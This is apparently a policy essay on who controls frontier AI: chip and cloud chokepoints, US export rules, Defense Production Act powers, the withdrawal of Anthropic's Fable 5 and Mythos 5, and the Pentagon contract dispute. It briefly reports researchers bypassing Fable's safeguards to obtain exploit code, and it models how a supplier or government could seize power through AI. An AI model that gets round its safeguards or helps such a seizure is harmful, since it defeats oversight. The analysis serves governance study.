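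OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all depend on ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They differ more in whose chip designs they use. Google trains Gemini mainly on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's processors, so it could move some work if one designer failed to deliver. OpenAI, Meta and xAI rely more heavily on Nvidia, although OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and is developing its own with Broadcom. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. Chinese developers use both Nvidia chips and domestic ones such as Huawei's, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes without EUV machines.

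The low score for cloud services covers ordinary websites and databases as well as AI, so it is weak evidence that the market for AI computing is competitive. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most, largely because of its TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so both depend on a few companies that also sell their own AI.

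### Five developers and one foundry

Suppose there are five frontier developers. Four buy chips from the same designer, and the fifth designs its own. One foundry makes both kinds of chip, using machines from one lithography company, and any of three companies can supply the memory. Two developers rent computing power from the same cloud provider, a third rents from another, and the other two own their data centres.

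| Stage | Separate sources | Developers still supplied if the largest source stops |
|---|---:|---|
| Lithography | 1 | none, once existing machines can no longer meet demand |
| Foundry | 1 | none |
| Memory | 3 | all five, with less to share |
| Chip design | 2 | one |
| Data centres | 4 | three |

Five developers therefore have two sources of chip designs but only one source of finished chips. Suppose that in a given year the foundry has a 5% chance of stopping supply, and each chip designer has an independent 10% chance. All five developers lose supply if the foundry stops or both designers do, which has a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1², or about 6%.

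If each developer instead had its own designer and foundry, with the same risks, it would have a 14.5% chance of losing supply. The chance of all five losing supply in the same year would be 0.145⁵, or about 0.006%, roughly a thousand times smaller than with the shared foundry.

A third chip designer would reduce the original 6% risk only to 5.1%, because the foundry could still stop everyone. A second foundry that could make both designs would reduce it to about 1.2%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why Google's and Amazon's chips protect developers against Nvidia much better than against TSMC.

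### Prices, queues and cut-offs

A supplier with this much power could charge more. How much that raises the cost of the final product depends on the input's share of that cost. Akimitsu shows that for a small change, the percentage rise in the product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price times that share. If memory makes up 10% of a server's cost, a 20% rise in its price makes the server 2% more expensive. AI processors make up much more of the cost, so Nvidia's prices matter more. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, costs so little per chip that its price barely matters, but a factory that needs gallium can't make the product without it.

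When chips are scarce, the supplier also decides who gets them first. Suppose a chip designer can deliver a million chips and four developers each order 400,000. The designer could give each developer 250,000, or it could fill one order and divide the rest equally, leaving the other three with 200,000 each. If these chips made up nearly all of the developers' compute, those three would each have about half as much as the favoured developer. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they would be about eight months behind, which is longer than the measured leads between the top developers.

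A queue like this can be hard to challenge, because the supplier might truthfully say that the favoured customer ordered earlier, paid in advance or had its data centre ready sooner. The supplier could also ask a customer for shares in return for a place near the front, and Nvidia already owns stakes in several developers that compete with each other.

How quickly a cut-off takes effect depends on the supplier's place in the supply chain. A cloud provider can end a developer's access within minutes. If Nvidia or TSMC stops deliveries, the chips already in data centres keep running, and the developer falls behind only as its rivals add more. If the rivals' compute doubles every six months, a developer that started level with them has half as much as they do after six months and a quarter after a year. An ASML embargo would be slower still, because foundries could keep using their existing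 machines until they needed parts or more capacity. The companies with the fewest substitutes are therefore the least able to stop a sudden bid for power, while cloud providers, which have more competitors, could act in time if they knew about it.

### What restrains a supplier

Developers and cloud companies sign contracts to reserve chips and data centres years ahead. A supplier that broke one could owe large damages, and other customers would start looking for more reliable suppliers. Contracts give less protection against governments, because they commonly excuse a supplier that stops deliveries to comply with the law.

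Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep several developers in business. If only one developer bought Nvidia's chips, it could demand lower prices or design its own replacements. Google and Amazon, both large customers, already design their own AI chips. TSMC, which buys ASML's machines, is in a similar position with ASML, since neither could easily replace the other.

Antitrust law is a weaker restraint. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* warns that chip and cloud companies can extend their power over developers by favouring their own products or making customers buy several products together, and that courts may take years to decide each case. It proposes adding rules that apply in advance, such as a duty to serve customers without discrimination. This duty would make it harder for suppliers to favour one developer, but someone would have to inspect their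 order books to enforce it. Akimitsu adds that no merger authority can create a second lithography company or force a foreign state to open a refinery.

### Whether a supplier could seize power

ASML and TSMC are badly placed to seize power themselves, partly because neither trains frontier models. If TSMC kept its AI chips instead of delivering them, it would need data centres, software and researchers before it could do much with them, and its customers would soon notice. It would also have to defy Taiwan's government and, very probably, the US government.

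Nvidia has some of what a supplier would need to gain concentrated power itself. It designs chips, trains its own models and has plenty of money, but it relies on TSMC to make the chips, and other companies own most of those it has sold. If the chips contained a hidden kill switch, Nvidia could disable all its customers' chips at once, even though it no longer owns them. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches. Customers have a strong reason to check, but modern processors are too complex for them to be completely sure.

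Google is the supplier best able to seize power. It designs its own chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, trains frontier models and rents computing power to Anthropic, one of the companies that might try to stop it. Google would need TSMC to make more chips for it, but could keep using the chips it already has without TSMC. If Google's leaders tried to seize power, they could also cut off some of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic's use of Amazon's and Nvidia's chips is a safeguard against this, although the other providers might not have enough spare capacity to replace what it lost.

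Amazon and Microsoft could do similar damage to developers that rent computing power from them. Either company might decide the outcome of the competition without having the best model itself, for instance by giving one developer the compute that another had been using. It would lose a valuable customer and expose itself to lawsuits, so it would probably take the risk only if it expected the favoured developer to win.

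### American control over foreign chips

Governments have already used suppliers to put pressure on developers. The United States claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the country. In 2020 it used this authority to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC. The cut-off worked, but Huawei survived it, and China had another reason to build its own supply chain.

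Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but it has repeatedly changed the terms. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there if the US government received a 25% payment (Voice of America, *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*). Nvidia, the largest chip designer, also influences the government. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with helping to reverse the ban.

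Chinese developers could avoid some of the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close that route, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

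That unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, 750. Leading developers use hundreds of thousands of such chips, so a Chinese company that stayed under the limit would have far too few to train a frontier model.

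The rule also covers chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need permission if it later rents its chips to a restricted customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre refuses to identify its customers, officials will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Companies must therefore collect information about who uses large amounts of compute, and this information would also help a government that wanted to pressure a particular developer.

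Another part of the rule affects who can become an alternative to Nvidia. Foundries and packaging firms need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers based outside a list of favoured countries cannot become authorised, and that Israel is not on the list. An Israeli company with a good design and a contract with TSMC might still have to wait for US approval.

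It is too early to tell how well the November rule works, but the older controls did not block all access to restricted chips. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America, though the sum includes buildings and electricity. Some sales are also legal. Observer reports that customers based in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under these controls. Moonshot expects that its major releases would take twice as long without overseas compute, which suggests that the new rule could still slow Chinese developers considerably.

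Export controls give the US government much more power over Chinese developers than over American ones, since selling chips to a data centre in Texas is not an export. American developers are more exposed when they build abroad. Holland & Knight reports that chips for the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI has planned a large data centre, now need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved. Officials could use these approvals to reward or punish a developer.

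No government controls the whole chain, but several could interrupt it. The Netherlands can block ASML's exports, Taiwan can block TSMC's, and South Korea is home to the two largest memory makers. According to Akimitsu, China produces about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium. It banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban a year later. A state that withholds gallium can slow developers' growth by delaying new chips, but it gains no direct way to command the developers or the AI running on their existing chips.

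Export controls may make it harder for one government to control the world's developers. If China builds its own complete supply chain, Washington will lose some of its power over Chinese developers and Beijing will gain more. Developers would probably split into two groups that depend on different governments, and those within each country would gain little independence. SMIC's sales rose by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, The Tribune reported, although the company still lacks EUV machines.

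### Nvidia's chief executive resigns and returns

Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 from Nvidia, a chokepoint in the supply of AI chips, after admitting to an affair. The New York Times had reported that American officials believed a woman close to him was passing information to Beijing. China denied this, and NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) said NPR had not independently confirmed the reporting.

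According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November. On 17 November its chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to do so. Nvidia announced the next day that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, based on that input, that Huang posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or explain what they had said.

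"The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A person familiar with the matter also said that Vice President JD Vance had helped make Trump's case to the board. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump himself had dialled into a board meeting. Trump declined to say whether he had.

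This is good evidence that a government can influence who runs the main supplier of AI chips without passing a law or issuing a public order. It is weaker evidence that officials could make Nvidia act against its own interests. Nvidia's shares had fallen steeply, and they rose by more than 31% on the day it announced Huang's return. Employees and investors had also petitioned for him. The directors could have reversed their decision for those reasons alone, with the government's assurances making the reversal easier to defend. The board also didn't follow Trump's suggestion, made on the day Nvidia announced the resignation, that Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, should replace Huang.

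Nvidia's importance to the economy also gave it some power over the government, because a president who needs its share price to recover has less freedom to threaten the company. The American stock market had just had one of its worst weeks since 2008, and Trump said this had "probably" affected his thinking about Huang.

None of these accounts mentions a request to favour or cut off a developer. Nvidia would find such a request harder to accept, because it would lose a customer's money and frighten the rest. But Huang may now feel indebted to officials who also decide where Nvidia can sell its chips. Nvidia's new board committee on national security and export controls will oversee compliance with trade rules, but that oversight is unlikely to cover the order in which American customers get their chips. If an official privately asked Nvidia to serve one developer before another, outsiders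 might notice only that the second developer's chips arrived late.

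## Laws that let one government command every domestic developer

Several American laws let the government give orders directly to companies, so officials don't have to work through an AI developer's chip supplier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so an administration could use the same law on all five at once.

How much legal power a president would need depends on whether he already has AI that obeys him. If the armed forces or security agencies already ran such AI, he might only have to stop developers from helping his opponents. Otherwise he would have to make a developer supply it, perhaps by training or altering a model. American law makes it much easier to stop a developer's work than to force a developer to work for the government.

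### What American law can compel

| Power | Operative words | Finding required | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders and allocation | "require acceptance and performance" of contracts; "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | The president deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Hours in some emergencies, otherwise up to about three weeks | Federal courts |
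| Defense Production Act: information demands | Obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" | The information is needed to carry out the act or to study industry | Usually weeks or months | Federal courts |
| Export Control Reform Act | "interim controls" on emerging technology | The technology is essential to national security | Immediate | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | "regulate, direct and compel" dealings in property with a foreign interest | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | The same day | Courts; Congress can end the emergency, but the president can veto its decision |
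| Compulsory taking | Private property for public use, with "just compensation" | Whatever the authorising statute requires | Depends on the statute | Courts decide whether the taking is lawful and what the government owes |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that agencies regularly use the act's priority orders, which move the government to the front of a supplier's queue. The act also grants a broader allocation power, which officials used to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have barely used since. In principle, this power might let a president decide how much of a data centre each customer gets. A company that wilfully disobeys an order risks criminal penalties, and one that breaks a private contract to obey is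 protected from damages.

To control the civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would confine priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The limit would be modest, since the president himself declares national emergencies.

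In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to order AI developers to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights (the trained parameters). Trump repealed the order when he returned to office. Such reports could help a government notice a company trying to take power. They could also help a government that was itself trying to take power identify the companies able to resist it.

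A less familiar part of the act lets companies coordinate. On 11 June 2026 Trump invoked it to replenish munitions after the war with Iran, finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (Britzky 2026, *Trump invokes law to increase weapons production*). His order provided for voluntary agreements, which the act shields from antitrust suits if companies follow its procedures. A president could try to use the same provision to bring AI developers together under government supervision.

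Congress can withdraw most of these powers by letting them expire. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and its next expiry date was 30 September 2026. A stopgap law extended various expiring powers to 11 December, but it is unclear whether these were included. The law firm Haynes Boone says that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can arguably place new orders under contracts that already have priority.

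The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis for most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so a president might use the act to cut off a developer's foreign customers. But the act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which may include AI output. It is also a poor fit for orders about American customers, unless a court accepted that a foreign investor's shares gave the investor an interest in the developer's own property.

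Taking a company's models or data centres would require a law that authorises it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A section of the selective service law still allows the president to order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses. The goods must be "articles or materials", and no court has decided whether a trained model is either.

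### Truman and the steel mills

The Supreme Court set the main limit on presidential seizures in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He said a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

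Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Neither authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to settle strikes. Two laws did allow the government to take property, but Truman's lawyers conceded he had not met their conditions. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that judges still use, under which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

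To seize the leading AI models, a president would need a statute that authorised it, and a court would decide whether the statute did. Calling the models vital to national security would not be enough. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein reads that decision as a sign that judges are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous words.

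Truman held the mills for 55 days and returned them on the day he lost in court. The tariffs were in force for most of a year before the court struck them down. If AI were improving very quickly, either delay could be long enough for an unlawful order to achieve its purpose.

### Whether a company can be made to train or alter a model

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare, and moved to exclude Anthropic from defense supply chains instead, so no court ruled on whether he could use the Act this way.

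Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. The allocation power supports that argument because it lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government here.

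An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for products the companies do not ordinarily supply. He argues that Congress would have granted that power clearly if it had intended to. The act's regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and government lawyers could argue that this covers retraining.

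The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had not given the courts that authority. But the FBI relied on a procedural law from 1789, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that the Supreme Court has not settled. If choosing how a model behaves is an editorial decision, the First Amendment may forbid the government to dictate it.

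Some changes take more than new contract terms but less than retraining. Anthropic enforces many of its limits with classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests, and it can turn these off without changing the main model. Its Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic already supplies it to selected partners. Officials who wanted a model without safeguards could say they were ordering an existing product.

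Joel Dodge, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). But Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat of an order changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic did not change its behaviour in response to the threat in February.

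### The order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21pm that Friday, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text published by News Times (2026).

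That wording covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

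Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. By his account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

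Amazon's report led the government to take Anthropic's best products off the market, which Amazon could not have done with its non-voting shares in the company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS), told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. It later ran its own tests, in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent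 process set out in law.

Outsiders were also divided over the order. The law firm Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, sided with the administration, while a group of security specialists said the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer networks.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that these included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

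By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also committed to giving officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious bypasses, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation with government testers, but Anthropic expanded that cooperation while the government was deciding when it could sell its best model again.

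After its formal order to Anthropic, the government did not publicly place similar controls on any other developer's model, and it reportedly had no plans to do so for models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step", and DW identifies it as OpenAI. The general release followed in July.

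Kessler linked requests to orders fairly plainly in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to submit a model for voluntary testing. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Was access to Fable an export?

The order rested on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this through "is informed" letters, which are private and take effect without public consultation. It had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control a particular frontier model. Kessler said that such letters did not require formal agreement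 from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

It is doubtful that the law covers using a model over the internet. Users send Fable a question and receive an answer, and the model's weights never leave the computers that run it. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which BIS concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

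The government's best argument may be that foreign companies could distil Fable. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because engineers can similarly reconstruct source code from the version of a program that computers run, and giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Export law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review, so Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order had removed two models worldwide for more than two weeks, and no court had decided whether it was lawful.

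### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's government needs less legal justification to command developers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, even when no emergency has been declared. Since August 2023, developers have also had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A company that objects is unlikely to win in court, because the Communist Party directs the judges as well as the ministries.

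Chinese officials can also direct several companies at once without a public order. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. The companies wanted the chip, so this is fairly good evidence that the government prevails when they disagree. Chinese developers under Beijing are therefore closer to a single actor than American developers under Washington, although Beijing cannot recall open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded.

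Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce such orders with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts. The act doesn't let the Commission make Mistral work for an army, because national governments remain responsible for defence.

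In a serious emergency, British ministers can make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition property "with or without compensation". The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after thirty days in any case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so these powers could apply to some of a frontier developer's staff and offices, though probably to much less of its computing power.

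### When five companies count as one

In the earlier example, five rivals with a 0.7 chance each of stopping a bid for power together had a 0.998 chance of stopping it. Now suppose all five are American, and there is a 0.2 chance that the government backs the bid and switches them all off. The chance of stopping the bid falls to about 0.80, and a sixth American developer would barely change it. A foreign developer beyond the government's reach, with only a 0.5 chance of stopping the bid, would raise the overall chance to about 0.90.

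These figures are invented and assume that every company obeys. That assumption is reasonable for an order to withdraw a model, because in June Anthropic complied with one within hours even though it thought the order was wrong. Lutnick could have sent the same letter to five companies with little more effort.

Courts and Congress could intervene. A judge can sometimes suspend an order within days, and a company can obey under protest while it sues. In July, members of both parties questioned BIS's approach, but a new law to limit the president would normally need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Congress may also give the government more power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

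Staff refusal offers some protection against forced retraining, because an order binds the company but its engineers can still resign. Refusal is a weak defence against an order to withdraw a model, because turning one off takes very few people.

An order is harder to keep secret when more people have to know about it. Suppose a government secretly orders five developers to retrain their models, and fifty people at each must help, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing the order. One company would have about a 36% chance of keeping the secret, but the chance that all five would keep it is only about 0.6%. If the order involved just five people at each company, the chance that all five companies would keep it secret would be about 60%.

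Governments have secretly compelled companies to help with operations that need few people. From 2007, the US National Security Agency collected users' communications from American internet companies, eventually nine of them, through a programme called PRISM. Yahoo challenged the demands in a secret court and lost in 2008. The public learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A company's lawyers and a few engineers can hand over data without most of their colleagues knowing, but building an army's AI to obey illegal orders would probably involve many more people.

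Having several American developers thus does little to stop the government from shutting them all down, but it is still a check when the government wants them to build something they object to. Foreign developers are the main remedy for a shutdown. For example, Washington could not have remotely disabled the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face ran on its own machines in July. But such models are several months behind the best American ones, and a president's opponents would need a lot of computing power to run many copies. Most computing power in the United States belongs to companies the president can give orders to.

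## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and what its rivals did

Even a developer that no government can shut down can check a bid for power only if it is willing to resist. The fifth premise is that developers are willing, and the best evidence on it comes from 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told AI developers to drop their own limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Developers had to choose between pleasing a powerful customer and limiting what it could do with their AI, although nobody was attempting a coup and the department asked only for lawful uses.

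### Two exclusions and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the main facts, which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms because it could not see what the military did with the model or block a forbidden use.

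In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so every developer faced the same condition.

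Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

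Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The ban could have harmed Anthropic far more than losing the department as a customer.

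### What OpenAI agreed to

That evening Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the department's classified networks. The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract, which permitted use of the models for all lawful purposes, the condition Anthropic had rejected. The published terms also barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control, and required any handling of Americans' private information to comply with existing surveillance law.

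These clauses forbade much less than Anthropic's terms. Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare altogether, while OpenAI ruled it out only where the government's rules already did. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. OpenAI answered that its contract fixed the rules as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits by later changing its policy. OpenAI also kept the models in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, and had security-cleared employees oversee the work. It may therefore be better able to notice a breach than Anthropic was.

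Critics thought the surveillance clause was weak, and within days OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The department thereby accepted something close to one of the two limits it had refused from Anthropic. However, the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and outsiders cannot check how the published clauses fit with the rest of the contract. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", but he may have been biased because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

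No other leading developer publicly turned down the department's terms. xAI had already accepted them for classified work. Seven companies signed agreements in May, and Anthropic was not among them.

Rivals and their staff did support Anthropic in ways that required less sacrifice. OpenAI said the department should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had received. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep Anthropic's two limits. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit, and Microsoft filed one in California. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the agreement. Public and internal criticism probably helped tighten the surveillance clause,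 but OpenAI kept the contract.

### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Both let the department exclude a supplier if that is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define the danger differently and send disputes to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
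| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the department may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
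| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that it had not given the company a hearing first. The department had supported the speech finding in its four-page justification, where it wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary planning sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had deployed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

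Officials' behaviour was further evidence that they did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Amodei in an email about a possible contract that "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude, but struck down the designation under section 3252 and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

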